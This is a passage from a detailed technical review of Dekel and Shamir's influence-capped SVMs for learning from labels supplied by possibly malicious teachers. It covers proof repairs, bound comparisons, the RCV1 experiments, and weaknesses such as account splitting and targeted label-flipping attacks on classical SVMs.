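That limit refers to the average over all labels, whereas a good teacher's dual variables resemble a random sample from the good labels. Dekel and Shamir bridge the difference with a worst case. Whatever the evil labels do, the overall average is lower than the good labels' average by at most $|S^e|/m^2$. They subtract this allowance from the slack and apply Hoeffding's inequality to what is left, once for each good teacher. (Draws without replacement depend on one another. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* deals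 with this through a lemma, also Hoeffding's, that carries such results over from independent draws.)

This argument has a gap. Dekel and Shamir treat a good teacher's dual variables as a random sample by supposing that all the labels exist first, that these labels fix the optimal dual variables, and that the good examples are then distributed at random among the good teachers. That would be valid for a plain SVM. But the capped problem includes a constraint for each good teacher, and which dual variables enter that constraint depends on which examples the teacher received. A different assignment of examples could produce a different solution, so the dual variables are not fixed before the examples are assigned.

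The proof can be repaired by first solving an easier problem that keeps the influence cap only for the evil teachers. If ties are broken by a rule that ignores who labelled the good examples, the solution $\alpha^\circ$ doesn't depend on how those examples are assigned to the good teachers. The same Hoeffding calculation then shows that, with the stated probability, $\alpha^\circ$ stays strictly within every good teacher's limit.

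When it does, $\alpha^\circ$ satisfies all the constraints of the full problem. Adding constraints can't raise a maximum, so $\alpha^\circ$ is optimal there too. It leaves room under every good teacher's cap, so the multipliers on those caps are zero and the proposition is true as stated.

This version of the proof also needs weaker assumptions than Dekel and Shamir's. It holds even if the evil teachers see every good example and its label, provided they don't know which good teacher holds which example. It does require the good teachers to be interchangeable. If one good teacher makes more mistakes than the others, that teacher's dual variables are not a random draw from the common pool, and the calculation no longer covers that teacher.

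### The two results want different values of epsilon

With the example's numbers, the slack term in Theorem 2 is $\frac{1000}{750}\cdot\frac{3}{5} = 0.8$, so the factor is $\#V/|S^g| + 0.8$. Even if the low-margin term were zero, the bound would be only a fifth below the plain SVM's.

Theorem 2's guarantee is even weaker in absolute terms. Any improvement needs more than 80% of the good labels to meet the raised requirement, which is possible only when $R\|w^\star\| > 2$. Theorem 1's bound is then above 1. Four fifths of that bound is still more than 0.8, and $w = 0$ has a gap below 1. The example therefore illustrates Proposition 1 well, but Theorem 2 guarantees almost nothing for it.

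More data helps less than one would hope. Dekel and Shamir point out that the slack term shrinks like $\epsilon/\sqrt m$ as the training set grows, if the set of teachers and their shares of the labels stay the same. This is true for a fixed $\epsilon$. Proposition 1, however, requires $\epsilon$ to exceed $|S^e|\sqrt{|S_t|}/m$, which grows with the square root of a teacher's labels. With teachers of equal size, substituting this into the slack term gives

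$$\frac{m}{|S^g|}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{|S_t|}}\ >\ \frac{m}{|S^g|}\cdot\frac{|S^e|}{m}\ =\ \frac{|S^e|}{|S^g|}.$$

When Proposition 1 justifies the condition, the slack term is always at least the ratio of evil to good labels, however much data there is. At best, combining the two results replaces $|S^e|/|S^g|$ in Theorem 1's bound with its square.

This can still be useful when evil labels are rare. Suppose 100 teachers give 1,000 labels each and ten of them are evil. With $\epsilon = 5.1$, Proposition 1 protects all 90 good teachers with 95% probability, and the slack term is 0.18. If $R\|w^\star\|$ is 3 and a tenth of the good labels have margins below the raised requirement of 1.44, the bound is 0.44 for the plain SVM and 0.12 for the capped one. The experiments use $\epsilon = 1$, at which Proposition 1 wouldn't apply to this case. If 40% of the labels are evil, $\epsilon = 1$ meets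 the proposition's requirement only for teachers who give at most six labels.

Most of the tension comes from the allowance $|S^e|/m^2$. The good labels' average dual variable exceeds the overall average by exactly

$$\frac{|S^e|}{m}\times(\text{average over good labels} - \text{average over evil labels}).$$

This reaches $|S^e|/m^2$ only if every good label has the maximum dual variable and every evil label has zero, that is, if the classifier satisfies every evil teacher and no good one. The method relies on the expectation that evil labels have the higher average dual variable. If their average in the solution $\alpha^\circ$ is at least as high as that of the good labels, no allowance is necessary, and the earlier bound of $e^{-2\epsilon^2}$ on each good teacher's chance of reaching the cap applies.

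The table shows how much this changes. It varies the number of labels but keeps the example's 40 teachers, a quarter of them evil, and its probability of 0.93.

| Labels per teacher | $\epsilon$ for Proposition 1 | Slack term | $\epsilon$ if evil labels average at least as high as good ones | Slack term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 4.25 | 0.57 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
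| 2,500 | 14.25 | 0.38 | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 26.75 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 0.02 |

The slack term levels off at a third with the allowance. As Dekel and Shamir say, it vanishes with more data when there is no allowance, but nobody can verify this favourable case from the training data, because that would require knowing which labels are evil. The favourable case fails in the example with the long instance, where the wrong label had the lowest dual variable.

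Proposition 1 is also stronger than Theorem 2 requires. It shows that good teachers have a price of zero, but the theorem only needs their required margins not to fall below 1. When teachers are of equal size, a good teacher may have a positive price as long as it is no higher than the average. For example, a good teacher who reaches the cap by bad luck would still meet this condition if the evil teachers' prices were much higher. The theorem's condition can therefore hold at values of $\epsilon$ for which Proposition 1 gives no guarantee, but Dekel and Shamir don't estimate how likely that is.

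### From the gap to mistakes on new examples

The gap concerns the SVM objective on the good training labels, and the user cares about errors on new examples. Dekel and Shamir say that a standard argument covers the step to new data and leave it out. A theorem by Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, does the job. It holds for every $w$ at once, which matters because $\hat w$ depends on the evil labels in ways nobody controls. Write $F_D$ for the objective with the average hinge loss over the whole distribution $D$ and regularisation weight $\lambda'$. Applied to the good labels, one version of the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

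$$F_D(\hat w)-\min_w F_D(w)\ \le\ 2\,\text{gap}(\hat w)+\frac{16R^2\,(32+\ln(1/\delta))}{\lambda m}.$$

The last term shrinks as the data grow, but its constants are large. With $R = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, it falls below 0.1 only once $m$ reaches about 56,000. The part that evil teachers cause does not shrink, and it is doubled.

A wrongly classified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the average hinge loss, and a small objective guarantees few errors. The reverse doesn't hold, and the example with twenty labels shows how misleading the gap can be:

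| | Plain SVM | Capped SVM, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the gap | 0.71 (Theorem 1) | 0.92 (Theorem 2) |
| Actual gap | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Common instances | right | right |
| Rare instances | wrong | right |

By this measure, the plain SVM is very slightly better, because the capped SVM's longer $w$ increases the regularisation term by more than it reduces the loss on the one good rare label.

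Hinge loss and error rate would still differ even if the gap were zero. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) studies data where a linear classifier is the best possible one and each label is more likely right than wrong. It proves that minimising the hinge loss on such data can approach the lowest possible hinge loss and still leave the error rate a fixed amount above the best one, no matter how many examples the learner has. This can happen even when all the teachers are good, since their labels may include whatever ambiguity $D$ contains.

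### What a comparison of upper bounds leaves open

Dekel and Shamir caution against relying too heavily on their comparison because it is between two upper bounds. If the capped SVM's bound is 0.12 and the plain SVM's is 0.44, the plain SVM's actual gap may still be only 0.05. To prove that the cap helps on some kind of data, one would need a *lower* bound on the plain SVM's gap there, or better, on its error rate, which Dekel and Shamir don't give.

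This worry matters because a plain SVM can do far better than Theorem 1 suggests. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, considers an adversary who may choose a fixed share of the examples and flip their labels. This adversary is stronger than an evil teacher, who can't choose which examples he receives. Talwar proves that, for certain kinds of data, a classifier trained by minimising the hinge loss, with a limit on $\|w\|$ in place of the regularisation term, makes almost no mistakes on clean examples. This holds even if the share of flipped labels stays constant as the number of dimensions $d$ grows.

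The proof relies on a condition that holds at the solution, rather than on the value of the objective. The pulls of all the labels on $w$ must cancel there, apart from the effect of the limit on its length. Suppose the classifier gets a clean instance wrong, and many other clean instances have similar margins. Then those instances are also wrong or nearly so, and they all pull $w$ towards the correct classifier. To hold $w$ in place, the flipped labels would have to pull together in the opposite direction. But an adversary who controls only labels cannot choose where the instances point, and in well-spread data with many dimensions their directions largely cancel. The combined pull of the flipped labels is then roughly their number divided by $\sqrt d$. If the clean data lie further from the boundary than that by a constant factor, the flipped labels are too weak to hold $w$ in place.

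Hinge losses on many examples can be large in this situation, so a bound built on the objective, like Theorem 1, misses the effect. Talwar's conditions are demanding, though. Each class has to be a mixture of a few distributions that spread about evenly in all directions, and there must be more examples than dimensions. Word frequencies in news articles are unlikely to look like that. And in the worst case the pessimism is justified: Talwar cites a result that with a margin of $\gamma$ and a target error of $e$, minimising any convex loss can tolerate only a share of corrupted examples proportional to $e\gamma$. Theorem 1 implies the same order of magnitude, because $\|w^\star\|$ is at most $1/\gamma$ for good data with that margin. (The worst-case result comes from work on adversaries who may also replace instances, so it doesn't settle what evil teachers can do.)

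Later work has extended such guarantees without using information about who supplied each label. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) shows that a suitably reweighted hinge loss tolerates a constant share of examples with both instance and label corrupted, again under conditions on the margin and the distribution. However, the constant can be very small. In *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), the theorem about flipped labels allows a share of at most $1/2^{32}$, or about one label in four billion.

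## How did it do against a plain support vector machine?

Dekel and Shamir tested both algorithms on a large archive of news articles. In most tests, evil teachers did less harm to these algorithms than to a plain SVM. The teacher-dependent margin SVM had its largest advantage when many teachers were evil, and the step-capped SVM had its largest when few were.

### The Reuters test

The archive, Reuters Corpus Volume 1 (RCV1), contains about 800,000 English-language stories from August 1996 to August 1997. Every story has topic codes from one or more of four groups: corporate and industrial news (CCAT), economics (ECAT), government and social affairs (GCAT) and markets (MCAT). A rule-based program proposed the codes and human editors checked them, overruling the program at least once on 79% of stories (Lewis, Yang and colleagues, 2004, *RCV1*). The codes are therefore human judgements, and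 some errors remain.

Four groups make six pairs, and the classification problem for each pair is to decide which of the two groups an article belongs to. Dekel and Shamir dropped articles that belonged to both groups or to neither. They turned each remaining article into a list of numbers, one for each distinct word in the corpus, with higher numbers for words that are frequent in the article and rare in the corpus. Nearly all of these numbers are zero, because an article has about 240 words and the corpus has over half a million distinct ones.

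For each problem, they randomly split the articles into equal training and test halves 40 times. For each split, they randomly assigned the training articles to 100 imaginary teachers, made between 5 and 40 of the teachers evil, in steps of 5, and flipped every label on the evil teachers' articles. They left the test labels unchanged. Eight noise levels and 40 splits give 320 noisy training sets per problem, or 1,920 in all. They trained a plain linear SVM and the teacher-dependent margin SVM with $\epsilon = 1$ on each set.

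Ten evil teachers flip about 10% of the labels in this design. Because examples are assigned to teachers at random, a learner that ignores the teachers' identities faces ordinary symmetric label noise, the kind that some robust losses handle best.

Each teacher labels many articles. Lewis and colleagues count 381,327 CCAT articles among 804,414, and about a fifth of all articles belong to more than one group. Even if all the overlapping articles were in CCAT and had to be removed, each of the three CCAT problems would keep about 220,000 articles. Half of them are for training, so each teacher has at least 1,100 labels. At that size, $\epsilon = 1$ lets a teacher's average dual variable exceed the overall average by only 3% of the maximum, compared with 45% for a teacher with five labels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the method would work with search users who click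 only a handful of times.

Such a tight cap also puts these tests outside Proposition 1, so they had no guarantee that the cap would not limit good teachers. With 5% evil labels and $\epsilon = 1$, the proposition requires every good teacher to have fewer than 400 labels. Giving each teacher fewer labels wouldn't have provided a guarantee either. At $\epsilon = 1$, the proposition's upper bound on one good teacher's chance of hitting the cap is always at least 13.5%, and the bounds for 95 good teachers add up to far more than 1.

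### The excess-error ratio

The six problems differ in difficulty, so Dekel and Shamir compare the extra errors that bad labels cause. Let $e_1$ be the test error of a plain SVM trained on clean labels, $e_2$ that of a plain SVM trained on the noisy labels, and $e_3$ that of their own algorithm trained on the same noisy labels. The excess-error ratio is

$$\frac{e_3-e_1}{e_2-e_1}.$$

If bad labels raise the plain SVM's error from 4% to 9% and the new algorithm's error is 6%, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. The new algorithm has then suffered 40% of the damage. A ratio of 1 means that it did no better than the plain SVM, and a ratio of 0 means that the bad labels did it no harm at all. (A ratio of 0 is a demanding target. The SVM behind $e_1$ trains on the correct labels for *all* the articles, including those that the evil teachers went on to spoil. A learner that knew who was evil could only discard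 those articles.)

The ratio has one advantage on this corpus. If the editors' mistakes in the test labels are symmetric noise, they shrink every difference between two error rates by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

But the ratio hides how much was at stake, as these invented figures show:

| Plain SVM, clean labels | Plain SVM, noisy labels | New algorithm, noisy labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
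| 3% | 20% | 6.4% | 0.2 |
| 3% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.2 |
| 3% | 3.02% | 3.05% | 2.5 |

Switching algorithms is clearly worth it for the first problem but may not be worth it for the second. Dekel and Shamir report ratios without the underlying error rates, so a reader can't tell which of the two is closer to their results. The third row shows that the ratio is also unstable when noise barely hurts the plain SVM, because it is then one tiny difference divided by another, so results at the lowest noise levels deserve less weight.

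### The teacher-dependent margin SVM improves as noise rises

Dekel and Shamir report that their first algorithm's results varied with the problem and the noise level but were consistently no worse than the plain SVM's. Its advantage grew with the number of evil teachers. Its excess error was 20% of the plain SVM's on three of the six problems at the highest noise levels.

That is a large effect, but the theory doesn't predict the trend. For a given $w^\star$, both terms of the factor in Theorem 2 grow with the share of evil labels, so the capped SVM's guarantee weakens relative to the plain SVM's as noise rises. The measured ratio moved in the opposite direction. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only compares upper bounds, but it doesn't confirm it either.

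A better explanation may be that the cap can make the required margin negative for a teacher who flips every label, as in the example with twenty labels. His labels then stop the classifier from becoming too confident, but they don't affect a score that is on the wrong side or only slightly on the right one.

The same thing happens at higher noise in a simple case. Suppose all instances are alike, regularisation is weak, there is no slack, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped. The required margins are then

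$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\ \text{ for good teachers and }\ -\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\ \text{ for evil ones.}$$

With 40% of the labels flipped, these are 5 and $-5$. Good labels push up any score below 5, and flipped labels push down only scores above 5. In a plain SVM, flipped labels push down any score above $-1$. This is only a rough guide to what happened on RCV1, because news articles are not all alike, but a slack of 3% is close to no slack.

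Some of the plain SVM's excess error at 40% noise may come from a poor choice of the regularisation weight $\lambda$. Dekel and Shamir describe the SVM they trained on clean labels as well tuned, but they don't say whether they tuned $\lambda$ again for each noise level, or whether both algorithms used the same value. A plain SVM with a small $\lambda$ can fit individual flipped labels, especially with hundreds of thousands of word features, and a larger $\lambda$ limits this. If they chose $\lambda$ on clean data and kept it, any careful user would reduce the error by retuning it. Retuning wouldn't require clean labels, because under symmetric noise the better of two classifiers also disagrees less often with held-out noisy labels.

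### The step-capped SVM

The second algorithm applies the influence cap during training. It builds on Pegasos, which Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro published in 2007 and which trains an SVM on one random example at a time. At step $\tau$, the regularisation term first shrinks $w$. If the example's margin was below 1, Pegasos also adds $y_i x_i$ to $w$, multiplied by a step size of $1/(\lambda\tau)$, which decreases as training goes on.

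Since $w$ starts at zero and only changes in these ways, it is always a weighted sum of the labelled examples. The weight on an example, multiplied by $\lambda$, plays the part of its dual variable, and each update raises the weight of one example. The step-capped SVM keeps a running average of these weights for every teacher and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random example and work out the ordinary Pegasos update.
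2. Check whether the update would lift that teacher's average above the overall average by more than the slack.
3. If it wouldn't, make the update in full.
4. If it would, reduce the step size to the largest value that keeps the teacher within the limit. This value may be zero, in which case nothing changes.

At each step, the algorithm only needs to check the teacher whose example it used, which adds very little computation. An update for one teacher raises the overall average and shrinks the other teachers' weights in proportion, so it can't push any of them over the limit.

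For example, let 100 teachers have 1,100 labels each, with $\epsilon = 1$, and measure all averages as percentages of $1/m$. Suppose that at step 10,000 the overall average is 20%, which makes the limit 23%. An evil teacher's average is 22.5%, and one of his labels comes up with a negative margin. A full update would raise his average by 1 percentage point to 23.5%, so the algorithm makes an update of about half the size. If another of his labels comes up immediately afterwards, the update is almost zero. His labels can get larger updates again only after updates for other teachers raise the overall average, or shrinkage brings his own average closer to it.

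(Anyone who reimplements this has to be careful about scale. Dekel and Shamir write the cap in terms of the weights in $w$ itself, so the factor $1/\lambda$ missing from their formula for $w$ matters here. Read literally, the cap compares weights that are $1/\lambda$ times too large with an unchanged slack. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, the slack in the example shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.0003, and the cap would constantly hold back good teachers too. The paper doesn't settle which version produced the results.)

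The two algorithms use the same inequality but don't compute the same classifier. The teacher-dependent margin SVM finds the exact minimum of a convex objective. The step-capped SVM limits each step as it takes it, without a stated objective, so its result may depend on the order of the examples. It also keeps the required margin at 1 for every teacher.

Dekel and Shamir repeated the RCV1 experiment with this algorithm. With 10 evil teachers out of 100, its excess error was 60 to 70% of the plain SVM's. Its advantage faded as the number of evil teachers grew, the reverse of the first algorithm's pattern. They call the difference surprising but don't explain it.

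The fixed required margin may be the reason. Under either algorithm, a tight cap still lets evil teachers who hold 40% of the labels have about 40% of the total weight, so the amount of influence can't account for the difference. But the two algorithms put that weight on different labels. The first relaxes the evil teachers' requirement, so their weight ends up on the labels that the classifier contradicts most strongly. These belong to articles that it classifies correctly by a wide margin, where a pull in the wrong direction does the least harm. In the step-capped SVM, every flipped label that the classifier contradicts has a margin below 1, so it gains weight whenever the algorithm draws it while its teacher has room under the cap. Some of that weight goes to articles close to the boundary. The good labels easily outweigh this effect when 10% of the labels are evil, but by much less when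 40% are. This is a conjecture, and one could test it by checking which labels carry the evil teachers' weight after training.

If the patterns are real, they make it hard for a user to choose an algorithm, because the user doesn't know how many teachers are evil. On these results, the teacher-dependent margin SVM is the safer choice, because it was never worse than the plain SVM and helped most when the labels were worst.

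### Teachers who specialise in a topic

In practice, teachers rarely receive equal, randomly chosen sets of articles, so Dekel and Shamir ran another test in which each teacher labels articles on one topic. They report its results only for the step-capped SVM, so the algorithm backed by theory has no published results except when articles are assigned at random.

RCV1 uses 103 topic codes. Four are large groups, and the other 99 are narrower topics within them. Dekel and Shamir turned each narrower topic into a teacher who labels the articles that have that code. Many articles have several of these codes, so they picked one of the matching teachers at random. For example, Lewis and colleagues reproduce a story about a jump in the share price of Tylan General, an equipment maker. It has four of the narrower codes, so any of four teachers could receive it.

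The number of evil teachers is a poor measure of noise because the topics vary enormously in size, and the smallest code in the corpus covers just five articles. Dekel and Shamir saw cases where 5 evil teachers controlled a large part of the training set and others where 40 controlled only a small part. A teacher's topic may also have little to do with the classification problem. In CCAT against ECAT, for example, the sports teacher gets only sports stories that also have a corporate or economic code. Dekel and Shamir therefore plotted each run separately against the share of flipped labels, rather than averaging over runs with very different amounts of noise.

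An evil specialist also makes the chance of a wrong label depend on an article's topic, so the noise is no longer symmetric, even for a learner that ignores who the teachers are. Reuters' policy was to add the code of the large group whenever a story received one of its narrower codes. In the CCAT against GCAT problem, a corporate specialist's articles should therefore all belong to CCAT, apart from coding errors. If he is evil, he labels them all as government news, and the learner sees correct labels for his topic only where it overlaps with another teacher's.

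The step-capped SVM coped with this fairly well. On five of the six problems it beat the plain SVM in more than half the runs, and at low to moderate noise its excess error was often 40% of the plain SVM's or less. The 40% figure isn't comparable with the 60 to 70% in the random deal, because it describes the more successful runs, at a range of noise levels.

The exception was CCAT against ECAT, where the algorithm did slightly worse than the plain SVM at very low noise and no worse at moderate to high noise. The slight loss could be an artefact of dividing by a tiny difference, or it could be a real effect of limiting the influence of honest specialists whose topics are hard to classify. One can't tell which without the error rates. On all six problems, the advantage was no longer noticeable once more than 35% of the labels were wrong.

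I think this is the most encouraging of the three sets of results for practitioners, because it doesn't depend on the assumption real data are most likely to violate.

 

### One corpus, one attack and one rival

All of these results come from a single archive. Two random halves of the same articles share about half their contents, so the 40 splits are far from independent, and the 1,920 training sets provide less evidence than that many independent sets would. Repeating the comparison across 40 splits shows that the results don't depend on a lucky split, but it can't show that the results would carry over to images, search clicks or shorter texts.

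The attack is also simple. Dekel and Shamir say that they chose the most obvious one, and that a more sophisticated and harmful one probably exists. A teacher who flips more than a thousand labels is easy to spot. Suppose a first classifier, trained on all the labels, is wrong about 20% of articles. It would disagree with about 20% of a good teacher's labels and about 80% of an evil teacher's. With 1,100 labels per teacher, the standard deviation of these figures is only 1.2 percentage points, so the two groups wouldn't overlap. Deleting the evil teachers' labels would then lose little except some training data, and would probably bring the excess-error ratio close to zero.

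The natural method to compare against is therefore teacher pruning, but the RCV1 experiments include neither pruning nor a robust loss. Dekel and Shamir test pruning in *Vox Populi* on real labels from Mechanical Turk, but they measure how many wrong labels remain, not how well a classifier performs afterwards, so those results can't be compared with the excess-error ratios. The only baseline in the RCV1 experiments is the plain SVM, which neither uses the teachers' identities nor makes any allowance for wrong labels. Beating it shows that the cap helps, but a much simpler remedy might have done as well.

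A later test could have settled this, but there seems to be no published replication of the RCV1 experiments and no later comparison that includes either algorithm. One may exist in a rarely cited paper. The closest follow-up, *What if the Irresponsible Teachers Are Dominating?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2010), studies teachers who label at random without looking at the example. It proposes a way to pick out the good teachers and reports promising results even when the irresponsible ones are in the majority. Dekel and Shamir's assumptions exclude that case if the irresponsible teachers also supply most of the labels. The RCV1 experiments include no random labellers, which are a more realistic model of a bored worker or a simple bot than teachers who get every answer wrong.

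## When can bad teachers still get through, and when do honest ones suffer?

An evil teacher gets past the influence cap whenever his average dual variable exceeds the overall average by less than the slack. To see when this happens, multiply all dual variables by $m$, so that the maximum is 1. Suppose evil teachers hold a share $q$ of the labels and each of them mislabels a share $f$ of his examples. Suppose also that every wrong label has the maximum weight of 1 and that correct labels average $g$, whoever gave them. An evil teacher's average is then $g+f(1-g)$, and the overall average is $g+qf(1-g)$. In the plain SVM's solution, an evil teacher with $n$ labels exceeds his limit only if

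$$f\,(1-g)\,(1-q)\ >\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt n}.$$

If no teacher exceeds the limit, the plain SVM's solution already satisfies every cap, so the teacher-dependent margin SVM returns the same classifier. The table shows how large an account must be before the cap can limit it at $\epsilon = 1$.

| Share he mislabels, $f$ | Average of correct labels, $g$ | Evil share of all labels, $q$ | Smallest account the cap restrains |
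|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% | 2 labels |
| 100% | 0.1 | 40% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 153 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 10% | 124 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 10% | 12,346 |

These figures flatter the method, because wrong labels don't always have the maximum weight.

### Small accounts

No teacher's average can exceed 1, so if the overall average is $a$, the cap has no effect on a teacher with at most $(\epsilon/(1-a))^2$ labels, even one who gets everything wrong. With $a = 0.3$, this limit is two labels at $\epsilon = 1$ and 18 at $\epsilon = 3$.

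A spammer can exploit this by opening more accounts. Suppose he makes 1,000 false clicks, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the overall average stays at 0.3:

| Accounts | Clicks per account | Limit on each account's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2 | none |

This is a serious weakness, since Dekel and Shamir's opening example is a search-engine optimiser who poses as many users. It also affects their second theorem, whose slack term becomes ten times as large when an attacker spreads the same evil labels evenly over 100 accounts instead of using one.

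A smaller $\epsilon$ would catch some of these accounts. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the limit for two labels is 0.48, but an honest account with one label at the maximum weight and the other at zero also exceeds it.

The step-capped SVM treats accounts with few labels differently because its steps are large early in training. One full update for an account with two labels would then raise that account's average far above the limit, so the algorithm shrinks even the first update for such an account, honest or not. It does this until it has drawn about half as many examples as the training set holds. After many passes over the data, its steps are small and the spammer escapes the limit here too.

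The learner can counter this by treating accounts as one teacher when their payment details, network addresses or hours of activity suggest they belong together. Merging the 500 accounts in the last row would bring their limit back down to 0.33. Wrongly merging honest accounts does little harm if the examples were assigned at random, because the merged group still holds a random sample of the good labels. However, the learner must not use the labels to form groups, because a group chosen for disagreeing with the classifier will have a high average even if everyone in it is honest.

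Grouping also has to separate spammers from honest users. Suppose correct labels average 0.1 and spam makes up 22% of the data, so the overall average is 0.3. A group with 1,000 labels then exceeds its limit only if more than about 26% of them are spam. A spammer who shares his network addresses with many honest users can keep the group below that level. If the group exceeds its limit, the cap also restrains the honest users in it.

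Even when the learner can't link accounts, it can check whether small accounts are a problem. If examples are dealt out at random, honest accounts of every size should have about the same average in a plain SVM. If thousands of accounts with two labels each average 0.6 and larger accounts average 0.2, many of the small ones are probably bad, though the learner can't tell which ones from this check.

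### A few well-chosen wrong labels

An evil teacher with a larger account can stay under the cap by mislabelling only some of his examples. If ten of 40 teachers are evil and each teacher labels 25 examples, then with $\epsilon = 1$ and $g = 0.3$ each evil teacher can mislabel nine examples without exceeding his limit. That makes 90 wrong labels in 1,000. The cap is much stricter with large accounts. If ten of 100 teachers are evil and each teacher labels 1,100 examples, then with $g = 0.1$ each evil teacher can mislabel only 40, so fewer than 0.4% of all labels are wrong.

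Whether 9% matters depends on which labels are wrong. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) was a preliminary study of how well SVMs withstand deliberately wrong labels, and later studies measured the damage in more detail. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues flipped 20 of 200 training labels in an artificial data set with a curved boundary between the classes. They used a kernel, which lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. When they chose the labels to do as much damage as possible, the test error rose from 2.5% to 21.75%.

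They also trained on 500 examples from each of five real data sets. With 20% of the labels flipped, their chosen flips brought the error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing when the classes are balanced. Flips made at random or by two simple selection rules barely brought it to 30%.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared chosen and random label flips on six data sets, including handwritten digits (MNIST) and simulated radio traffic (OMNeT). The table shows the test error of an undefended SVM in per cent, averaged over flip rates from 0 to 30%. "Nearest" and "farthest" refer to distance from the boundary of an SVM trained on clean labels. "Optimised" is the more damaging of their two optimised selections.

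| Data set | Random | Nearest | Farthest | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.64 | 6.73 | 12.93 | 17.13 |
| Acoustic | 27.80 | 26.76 | 39.22 | 43.87 |
| Ijcnn1 | 16.79 | 13.90 | 34.42 | 32.60 |
| Seismic | 25.45 | 20.68 | 33.16 | 33.93 |
| Splice | 24.77 | 22.79 | 31.60 | 30.47 |
| OMNeT | 29.19 | 30.64 | 36.75 | 42.79 |

Random label flips did almost no harm on MNIST, but optimised flips did. Weerasinghe and colleagues write that flipping the labels nearest the decision boundary did the least damage in every test, but by their own figures random flips did less damage on MNIST and OMNeT.

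Flips far from the boundary are awkward for the influence cap, because it reduces the weight of the most strongly contradicted labels last. On RCV1, where evil teachers flipped everything, this may have been an advantage. It is less reassuring if a teacher flips only the far ones. (The two studies disagree about non-linear SVMs. Xiao and colleagues found distant flips harmful mainly to linear SVMs, but Weerasinghe and colleagues' figures show large damage with a kernel too.)

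The cap also limits only a teacher's average, so a few of his labels can carry most of his influence. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* identifies the SVM's reliance on its support vectors as a security risk. A teacher with 100 labels and an average of 0.1 may have ten labels at full weight, all about the same kind of example. If those labels move the boundary, their dual variables can fall, as happened with the single wrong label on a long instance.

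Neither study tested a capped SVM, and both assumed a stronger adversary than an evil teacher. Xiao and colleagues' attacker knows the learning system and all the training data, and can flip any labels up to a fixed number. Evil teachers see only the examples they receive and choose among those. This limit may not protect the learner much, since a large random pile resembles the whole data set. The training sets also had at most 1,500 examples, because the optimised selections take too long to compute for larger sets. A handful of labels may well matter less among the hundreds of thousands of RCV1 articles.

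Weerasinghe and colleagues' own defence weights each label by the geometry of the examples around it, without using teacher identities. Against the optimised flips in the table, it cut the average error on MNIST from 17.13% to 6.64%, but on Splice only from 30.47% to 26.64%. It became less effective at a flip rate of 30%, which they suspect is because flipped labels then too often have other flipped labels as neighbours.

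An adversary who knows nothing about the classifier can still do great damage by flipping labels in only one class. Laxman, Mittal and Venkatesan (2013), in *Error Correction in Learning using SVMs*, show this on a data set of 6,093 mushrooms. They flipped about 2,200 labels, or 36%, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing scores 0.5. An SVM tuned on the corrupted labels scored 0.94 when the flips fell equally on both classes. When they all fell on one class, it scored 0.54 or 0.50, depending on the class. The corrupted data still held much of the information, because their own method, a vote among many SVMs trained on small samples with equal numbers from each labelled class, scored at least 0.97 in both cases.

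Dealing examples to teachers at random prevents a minority from mounting an attack this strong. To flip 2,200 labels in one class, the adversary must hold at least 70% of that class. Evil teachers who hold 36% of randomly dealt examples hold about 36% of each class, so most labels in both classes remain correct. If teachers choose their own examples, evil teachers could take most of a class.

### Hard data and heavy regularisation

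On hard data, many correct labels also fall below the required margin, so their dual variables are high too and a bad teacher hardly stands out. If the dual variables average 0.9 overall and $\epsilon = 1$, the cap can't restrain a teacher with 100 labels or fewer. If the average is 0.97, that limit rises to 1,111 labels, which is about the size of the smallest teacher in the three CCAT problems on RCV1.

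A large $\lambda$ has the same effect on any data. The dual variables, before multiplying by $m$, add up to at most 1, so $\|w\|$ can't exceed $R/\lambda$ and no score can exceed $R^2/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $R^2$, every label has a margin below 1 and therefore the maximum dual variable. All teachers then have the same average, so the cap has no effect even at $\epsilon = 0$, and the classifier is a rescaled average of all the $y_i x_i$.

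This is less alarming than it sounds, because each teacher's share of the total weight then equals their share of the labels, which is the lowest the cap could make it. But a user who raises $\lambda$ because the labels are noisy also weakens the cap, and may end up with a plain SVM without noticing. They can detect this by checking whether the overall average is close to 1 and every $\nu_t$ is zero.

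### Honest specialists

If examples aren't assigned to teachers at random, an honest teacher may get harder or more unusual ones than other teachers do, which raises their average. Chance differences average out as a teacher gives more labels, but a real difference in difficulty doesn't. The slack the cap allows also narrows with more labels, even when they are honest. If a specialist's average is 0.3 in the plain SVM and the overall average is 0.1, the cap at $\epsilon = 1$ restrains them once they have more than 25 labels.

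The damage can be severe even when every label is correct. Suppose a classifier must recognise finance articles. Every article contains the word "bank", and nature articles also contain "river". Three teachers each label 80 finance articles, represented as $(1,0)$, as $+1$. A specialist labels 80 nature articles, represented as $(1,1)$, as $-1$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the plain SVM gives $w = (1,-2)$, which classifies every article correctly.

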